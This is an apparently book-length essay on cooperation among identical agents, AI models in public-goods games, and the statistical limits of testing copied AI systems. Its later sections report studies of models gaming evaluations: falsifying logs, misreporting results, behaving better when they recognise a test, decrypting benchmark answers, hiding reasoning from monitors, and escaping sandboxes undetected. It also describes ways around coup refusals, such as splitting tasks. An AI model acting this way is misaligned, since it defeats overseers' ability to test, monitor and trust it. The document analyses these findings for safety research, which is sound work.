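### What happens when people are sorted by type

Researchers cannot copy a person, but they can group people of the same type. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, did this with 92 people in Trento. In the first session, participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in random groups of four, where each token contributed paid 0.5 to every member. They also filled in a contribution table, made 24 choices about dividing money with a stranger, and answered a questionnaire. The researchers combined the four results to classify 32 people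 as reciprocators (their term for conditional cooperators), 17 as cooperators, who gave a lot whatever others did, and 29 as free riders. The other 14 did not clearly fit any type.

A week later, most participants played another 20 rounds in groups of their own type, without knowing that the researchers had sorted them. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Type | Mixed groups | Groups of one type |
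|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| Cooperators | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Free riders | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| No clear type | 8.7 | 10.1 |

The reciprocators changed most. In their own groups they contributed almost everything until about the sixteenth round, then cut their contributions to around 12 tokens by the end. This late drop suggests that some of them had been cooperating to keep the others cooperating. The free riders' contributions fell within a couple of rounds and reached zero in the final round.

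Everyone played in mixed groups first, so practice may have affected the results. Practice usually lowers contributions in this game, so it probably made the benefit of sorting look smaller. One leftover group, with three reciprocators and a free rider, sustained a fair level of cooperation. It was only one group, but it suggests that people can be more forgiving than the matching rule implies.

Suppose someone picked a participant from Trento at random and filled a society with people of that type. Weighting the averages in the table by the number of people of each type gives an expected contribution of about 12 tokens, compared with about 9 in mixed groups. The average rises because reciprocators contribute much more when they are together. But there would be a 32 percent chance of a society of free riders who contribute almost nothing. Copying left the average unchanged for thefts from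 separate tills because those thefts just add up. When people respond to one another, however, making them all alike can change the average as well as the spread.

Gächter and Thöni sorted people more simply and told them about it. After students had played the game once, the researchers put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on, and told the members of each group what the others had contributed. Over the next ten rounds, contributions averaged 13.9 tokens in the sorted groups and 9.5 in random groups. The top third of the sorted groups averaged 18.4, compared with 14.1 for the most cooperative third of the random groups.

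Excluding free riders can raise cooperation, as the middle groups show. Their members had given about 10 tokens in the first game, but they averaged 15.0 once they were together, compared with 9.7 in the middle third of the random groups. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many people are willing to cooperate but hold back for fear of free riders, and that these students relaxed when they saw their group had no strong free riders.

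Members of the lowest groups had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the first game. Once grouped together, the reported averages imply, they gave about 8 tokens, compared with roughly 5 in the least cooperative random groups, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Gächter and Thöni had expected the lowest groups to do worse than those random groups. These students could see that their group contained nobody to exploit, so they may have realised that they had to cooperate to earn more. Their contributions fell sharply in the final round, when they had no future cooperation to protect.

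The top groups hardly used the opportunity to punish and contributed about as much without it. The lowest groups punished more than any others but contributed an average of only 8.8 tokens, while the least cooperative random groups averaged 14.1 when they could punish (p = 0.053). Gächter and Thöni suspect that free riders are not much impressed by punishment from other free riders. If so, punishment needs a mixture of types to work well.

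A mixture of types protects against the worst case because the remaining people can restrain the free riders. It isn't valuable for its own sake, since cooperative people in both experiments did best without any free riders around them.

### Groups made up of one AI model

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five copies of the same model played a public-goods game for 20 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot paid 0.32 to every member. The instructions told each copy to maximise its own total earnings. The table shows the results when the copies could not communicate. Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation.

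| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 99.7% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek) | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen Plus (Alibaba) | 0% | 0 |

The researchers accessed these models in June 2026, and newer ones exist, so the figures don't show how each company's current models behave. But the figures range so widely that a society of copies of one of these models could have had nearly universal cooperation or none, depending on the model.

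The rates also overstate how generous the cooperative models were. Claude's copies cooperated in every round but gave only half of their tokens, far less than the reciprocators in Trento gave one another. Qwen's copies followed their instructions as a player who thinks about one round at a time would, so calling them exploitative may mistake obedience for greed.

Some results changed when Seyedin and colleagues reran the groups without communication as part of another experiment. Gemini cooperated 55.5 percent of the time instead of 96, and Grok 4.5 percent instead of 16. Groups of identical conditional cooperators could vary like this if small differences at the start led to different levels of cooperation. But each setup had only five trials, and the researchers did not report how much results varied between trials, so the cause is unclear.

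Letting the copies send public messages raised Claude's average contribution from 10 to 20 tokens. This fits the idea that similar agents can stay at a middling level until something moves them all together. Communication also helped most of the other models. With both public and private messages, Grok's cooperation rate rose to 95 percent and Qwen's to 62 percent.

Seyedin and colleagues report that a manager with the power to punish and reward brought Grok's rate from 16 to 100 percent and Qwen's from 0 to between 56 and 76 percent. But the groups with a manager could also communicate, unlike the comparison groups, and communication alone had produced most of the same improvement. It is therefore hard to tell how much punishment achieves among copies.

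Mixed groups offer better evidence that an agent's behavior depends on the other agents in its group. Four copies of Claude and one of Qwen, with no manager, cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, so the Qwen copy must have contributed in nearly every round. Qwen's free riding was therefore conditional, at least in part, and it had no good example to follow in a group of its own copies. This influence had limits, since removing the manager from groups of five different models lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 points whenever Qwen was a member. One agent in five that never contributes would lower the rate by 20 points, so Qwen alone could account for much of this drop. However, when both Qwen and Grok were present, both drifted towards contributing nothing.

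Elections rarely changed who was in charge. Groups of one model re-elected their first elected manager in all 27 elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 out of 48. These counts are weak evidence for Seyedin and colleagues' view that good governance requires diversity. If groups of one model had the same 1-in-12 chance of replacing their manager, they would still go 27 elections without a change about 10 percent of the time. Most of the groups were also cooperating well, so they had little reason to replace their manager.

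### Refusal when the workers are copies

Developers now decide, in effect, what sort of worker fills many jobs. MacAskill and Davidson argue that, if AI advances quickly, it will be as though a few companies were choosing humanity's entire workforce, from a wider range of personalities than people have. They mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a satellite alert of an American nuclear attack in 1983. Protocol required him to report it, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not. The outcome could have depended on which officer was on duty, whereas copies of one model would probably make the same judgement on every shift, good or bad.

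*AI-Enabled Coups* applies this to seizures of power. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove the need for human cooperation, and a leader might have them made loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because AI could replace the people who took part. The argument assumes that AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that governments and armies deploy it widely.

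Developers can try to build refusal into the systems themselves. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could remove the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. They ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse as a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

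If every copy reliably refused to help with a coup, the copies could be a stronger check than a human army. Soldiers vary, so a plotter who needs a few battalions may find them, but no copy would help. However, a plotter who discovers one way around the refusal may be able to use it on every copy. MacAskill and Davidson note that users can often overcome a model's character by retraining it, changing its system prompt or dividing a task into parts. An order to storm a parliament is hard to disguise from the soldiers who carry it out, but a copy that handles only the fuel deliveries may see no reason to refuse.

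All the copies would also share any gap in their training. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to create a new regiment of AIs that are loyal to him alone and able to break the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but nobody has forbidden it to create AIs that do not, so it carries out the order. Anthropic's constitution has a similar limit. It covers the company's general-access models, but the company also has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

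Most societies have had an honest majority. Steven Byrnes, who traces much of human honesty to the desire for approval, says that roughly 1 percent of people cooperate and tell the truth only when it benefits them. He thinks that even this share is damaging, and he shudders to imagine a world where it was 90 percent. In his view, the economy depends on most people following norms even when nobody is looking, and fraud is possible only because there is so much trust to exploit.

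One reply is that selfish people have good reasons to behave well. They want others to keep trading with them, they cannot be sure of getting away with fraud, and they benefit from laws that protect them from one another. In the lowest groups in St. Gallen, students who had given almost nothing in a single game cooperated to a fair extent when they had to keep dealing with the same people, which supports this reply. But their cooperation disappeared in the last round, which supports Byrnes's worry about situations in which a selfish agent has nothing more to lose.

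### Other models, human overseers and honest copies

Some variety can remain because several companies develop AI models. MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The group of four Claudes and one Qwen gives some reason to think that one developer's models can improve the behaviour of another's.

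How much protection this gives depends on how different the models are. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and MacAskill and Davidson expect only a handful of leading companies to remain and think they may copy one another's methods. Competition could also push them all towards models that refuse as little as possible, or it could make models more varied if customers want to choose their AI's character.

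People also remain in the system, which MacAskill and Davidson consider one of the main objections to their own view. People could set AI systems' goals, test them and retrain them even if they could check only a tiny fraction of what the systems do, much as chief executives direct companies without watching every employee. The objection seems strong for ordinary work, where mistakes cost money, so somebody will want to fix them. It is weaker for rare emergencies such as a constitutional crisis, because companies get little feedback about how their models behave in them.

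Human oversight does not depend on the copies' own disposition, so it could work even if every copy was dishonest, though the overseers still have to find out what the copies are doing. In experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, copies of Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about contributions when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why. When punishment was anonymous, they broke between 2 and 4.3 percent. DeepSeek broke none in either case, while Qwen broke about 21 percent in both. The differences between public and anonymous punishment are small and come from few trials, but they suggest that oversight that works on one model may not work on another.

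If the copies really are honest, most of this protection is unnecessary. The top groups in St. Gallen contributed as much without punishment as the best random groups did with it, and they saved the tokens that punishment would have cost. A company whose thousand copies never steal could likewise save most of what it spends on cameras, auditors and investigations. It should still keep some auditors, because if the copies turned out to be conditional types, nobody else would report the first theft.

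## What tests of a copied system can and cannot establish

Before the company opens its shops, it wants to know which of the thousand clerks it has copied. It can test a copy in ways that no employer could test a person. But a clerk who would turn dishonest only after hearing a certain rumour behaves just like an honest clerk until then, so the company can distinguish them only if its tests include that rumour.

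### Why copies are easier to test than people

Repeated testing changes people but not models. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that this advantage would disappear if models learned from their work.

Testers can also change one thing at a time. To test whether the rumour matters, they can run 1,000 copies through a day with the rumour and another 1,000 through the same day without it. Any difference too large to be luck must come from the rumour. Two groups of human clerks would also differ in who was in them, and the same clerks could not go through the same day both with and without the rumour.

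A company learns much more from a single theft if its clerks are copies than if they are different people. If one of a thousand separately hired clerks steals on a quiet day, the company learns almost nothing about the other 999. If the clerks are copies, one theft on a quiet day shows that the company copied one of the constant thieves, because nobody else in the original group steals without the rumour. The evidence is weaker when dispositions are less clear-cut. In the beta-binomial example, where clerks steal on 20 percent of days on average but differ in how often, one theft raises the expected rate for every other copy from 20 to 33 percent. A hundred honest days with no theft would instead lower it from 20 to about 1 percent.

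One correction also reaches every copy, but it can be hard to tell what it changed. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that pushes a model to falsify a log. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training misbehaved in 95.2 percent of runs, compared with 0.7 percent for the released model. Over the same period, the share of runs in which the model wrote about how someone might grade or monitor it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

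### How much a clean record rules out

If a model cheats with probability *p* in each run, the chance that testers see no cheating in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. That chance is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. When testers see no cheating, statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the upper limit on *p* at 95 percent confidence, and they call this result the *rule of three*.

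| Runs without cheating | Upper limit on the rate | Cases this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Tests of the usual size therefore can't rule out a large number of failures once a model is in use.

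Whether this matters depends on how many thefts it takes to cause serious harm. If each of a thousand copies has a 0.03 percent chance of stealing on a given day, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of them steals that day. That is a serious risk if one theft can empty the vault. A company that goes bankrupt only after 500 thefts is safe at this rate, as long as the copies steal independently and their situations resemble those in the test.

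The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and many tests break this assumption by asking the same thing in different words. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models' attitudes to self-interest with 180 prompts, six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and treated the 30 questions as the independent units. If a model gave good answers to all 180 prompts, counting prompts would put the upper limit at 1.7 percent, while counting questions would put it at about 10 percent.

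Some runs reveal little because the model never faces the choice being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. If a model refused in 700 of 1,000 runs and behaved well in the other 300, the upper limit on its rate of bad behavior when it did the work would be 1 percent, not the 0.3 percent calculated from all 1,000 runs.

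Testers can also miss cheating. In a separate study, UK AISI used an automated reviewer to look for cheating in its own tests, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the reviewer may have missed some cases. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a near-zero cheating rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in most of the environments tested. At first, the few runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors, because the model's account of its work sounded innocent. A closer check of the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its solutions.

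### Ten thousand runs but only one trained model

Ten thousand runs give a large sample of one model's conduct but only a single sample of what the training process produces. If that one model is good, the exact version of the rule of three still allows up to a 95 percent chance that the same process would produce a bad model next time. Ten good models with no bad ones would lower the limit to 26 percent, and it would take about 300 to reach 1 percent. Few developers could afford to train a large commercial model even ten times just to find out.

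McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, gave BERT, a smaller language model, the same further training 100 times, changing only random choices such as the order of the examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test questions. But when the questions swapped the subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

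The ordinary questions could not have shown which versions would fail on the swapped sentences. BERT is small and old, and the experiment tested grammar rather than honesty. But Zhong's 60 repetitions with a self-rewarding model also ended in very different characters. Neither experiment shows how much honesty would vary if a developer repeated the full training of a modern commercial model.

A company that upgrades its model should consider what its training tends to produce, because the new model comes from another training run and the old test results don't automatically apply to it. Even a company that keeps the model it tested can use this information to judge how likely the model is to have a trigger that the tests missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of evidence, drawn from experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, alongside tests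 of the models themselves to argue that they are unlikely to have severe hidden faults.

### Why repetition cannot find a missing trigger

Suppose the company has copied one clerk chosen at random from the original thousand. It gives one copy an unguarded till on a quiet day, and no money goes missing. This rules out a constant thief, as in the training lottery described earlier. The chance that the clerk is the honest type rises from 40 to 50 percent, as does the chance that the clerk is the conditional type.

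The chances are still 50 percent each after a second quiet day without a theft, and after ten thousand such days. By the rule of three, the company can then be confident that theft on quiet days is extremely rare, but there is still a 50 percent chance that it will lose money at every till the rumour reaches.

If the clerk knows that someone is watching, even the first result is doubtful. A thief who steals regardless will fail, so a pass leaves the other two types equally likely. But a careful thief will behave until the observer leaves, so everyone passes and the chances stay at 40, 20 and 40 percent. Repeating the observed test doesn't help in either case.

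Testing more kinds of situation does help. Suppose the company tries many different circumstances and judges that there is a chance *g* that one of them was the trigger. If no copy steals, the probability that the clerk is an honest type is

0.4/(0.4 + 0.4(1 − *g*)) = 1/(2 − *g*).

| Chance that the tests included the trigger | Probability of an honest type after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
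| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

We can't determine *g* from the test results, because it depends on how well the testers guessed possible triggers. Few would have guessed the one in Evans's seafood-recipe model.

The result also depends on the 50 percent starting point. If careful training made conditional types only a tenth as common as honest ones, a clean result on quiet days would leave a 91 percent chance of an honest type, even with *g* at zero. To justify such a figure, a developer would need evidence about what its training produces, and testing on more quiet days wouldn't provide that evidence.

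Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its risk report. It argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed if it is *pervasive*, meaning that it would show across situations. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues instead that the expected harm is low. One limitation it lists is that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

### Models that recognise a test

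The hardest trigger for dishonesty to test for is the model's belief that nobody is testing it. If the model recognises a test, that trigger is absent, however realistic the rest of the situation is.

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them questions meant to separate the two. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than its predecessors. However, a model that can spot tests when asked may not think about them while it works, and may not behave differently if it does.

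Some models consider, without being asked, whether they are being tested. OpenAI tested o3's conduct during part of its capabilities training, which itself included no such tests. The share of tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Its rate of misconduct fluctuated without a significant overall change, so the growing awareness did not make it behave better in these tests. OpenAI is concerned that if a model's good conduct depends on believing it is monitored, the model will behave well only when it believes this, and that belief may be wrong.

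The clearest recent example of a model acting on the belief that it is being tested comes from peralice's experiment, which used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of about five. peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and used one task. The result also shows that Fable 5.2 did not reliably treat the task as a test without the sentence, since adding it would otherwise have made little difference.

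Other evidence is mixed, and it contradicts the simple rule that models behave well whenever they notice a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. It also cites work in which a stronger internal sense of being tested changed different models' behaviour by different amounts and sometimes in different directions. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

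A model that recognises a test can even behave worse than it would in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has inferred that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model can also use information about a test to cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

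Repeated testing can catch a system that sometimes mistakes a test for real use, because its copies do not remember earlier tests. Suppose every copy of a clerk steals whenever she thinks nobody is testing her, and mistakes a test for an ordinary day 1 percent of the time. If those mistakes are independent, testing 300 copies gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one theft. A person would grow suspicious long before the three-hundredth test. But if every test contains the same giveaway, such as an obviously invented company name, all 300 copies will notice it. Using many different tests would therefore be better than repeating a good one.

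A very cautious clerk might steal only when she is certain nobody is testing her, and 300 tests could easily miss her. She would also stay honest in every real shop she suspected was a test, so her caution would limit the damage. The danger is greatest in work that testers can't imitate convincingly, such as running a large company's computer systems.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

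The rule of three uses only whether the model cheated in each run. Jones and colleagues get more information from the same number of queries by estimating the probability that each one produces the bad behaviour. A query that never produces it in a hundred attempts might still have a one in a thousand chance of doing so, or a one in a billion chance, and only the first is worrying when millions of people ask similar things.

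In most of their experiments, they calculated these probabilities directly from the model's probabilities for particular words. They then looked at how the highest probability in a set grows with the size of the set. In their data, the negative logarithm of that probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but could still predict it in a larger sample.

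Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison, their forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

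The method fits its trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. A trigger that appears in none of the test queries may not affect the trend. The forecast, like a record of ten thousand days without an incident, would then be reassuring only because the trigger had not come up.

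Another approach is to make the test more like real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates rates of bad behaviour in contexts like those of real conversations, though it still has trouble measuring very rare behaviour. Researchers have also tried to train models to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that none of the earlier training methods beat a basic approach of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. That approach needs some real examples to start with.

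### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can examine what happens inside a model as well as its answers, which nobody can do with a job applicant. As a model processes text, its units produce long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, that combines these numbers into a score for something like deception or awareness of being tested.

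*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a linear probe could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The models therefore had some internal record of the difference, whether or not they mentioned it.

Researchers can also weaken such a signal to see what the model does without it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which weakening one such signal moderately increased a Claude model's misconduct during tests, so awareness of the test seems to have made the model look better than it was. According to the same report, Apollo Research found no extreme misconduct in the model, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further work.

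Anthropic also uses internal readings to judge how often awareness of a test shapes a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 percent of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the choices changed, or whether for better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't use the 43 percent to correct the measured rate of misconduct.

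Internal readings can show a change that does not appear in a model's answers. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varied the harmful share. In Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, both the internal readings and the answers got worse as the harmful share grew. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, the internal readings also got steadily worse. But even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, its answers were no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. They got worse only when the harmful share reached 90 percent.

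When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, its answers got worse, in line with the internal readings. Qwen had behaved about as well in its reasoning as in its final answers, so it was not planning misconduct in the reasoning and hiding it in the answers. The reasoning seems to have overridden a tendency that was still present.

In the terms used here, Qwen had become a conditional type, and its trigger was the reasoning setting, which companies often change to save time or money. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and then turned reasoning off would have changed the behaviour of every copy. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

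Internal methods require access to the weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. *Rogue AI Agents* describes work by UK AISI in which probes for deception did well at first and then got worse on larger models and harder tasks. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it is hard to build one for a trigger that nobody has thought of.

### Watching copies at work

Observing a model in real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. Developers therefore run *monitors*, often other AI models, that read what an agent does and what it writes while reasoning. When a monitor raises an alarm, it can stop the agent or alert a person.

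The main question is how much cheating a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor has checked ten million uses and raised no alarm. If it catches half of all cheating, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 600 cases in a billion uses. If it catches only one case in a hundred, the limit rises to 30,000.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

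Models now need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

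In another test, the institute told models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, even though this was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of runs, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In a separate test before release, the same model considered whether it was being tested in 96 percent of runs.

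The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. These results show what models can do when told to avoid a monitor, but not how often they would try to avoid one for their own reasons. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

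Copying can make even a poor monitor effective. If a thousand copies each steal once and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of noticing each theft, it is almost certain to notice at least one, and the company then has reason to suspect every copy. This works only if the monitor's misses are independent. A thousand copies of one clerk may all hide the money in the same place, and a monitor that doesn't look there will miss every theft.
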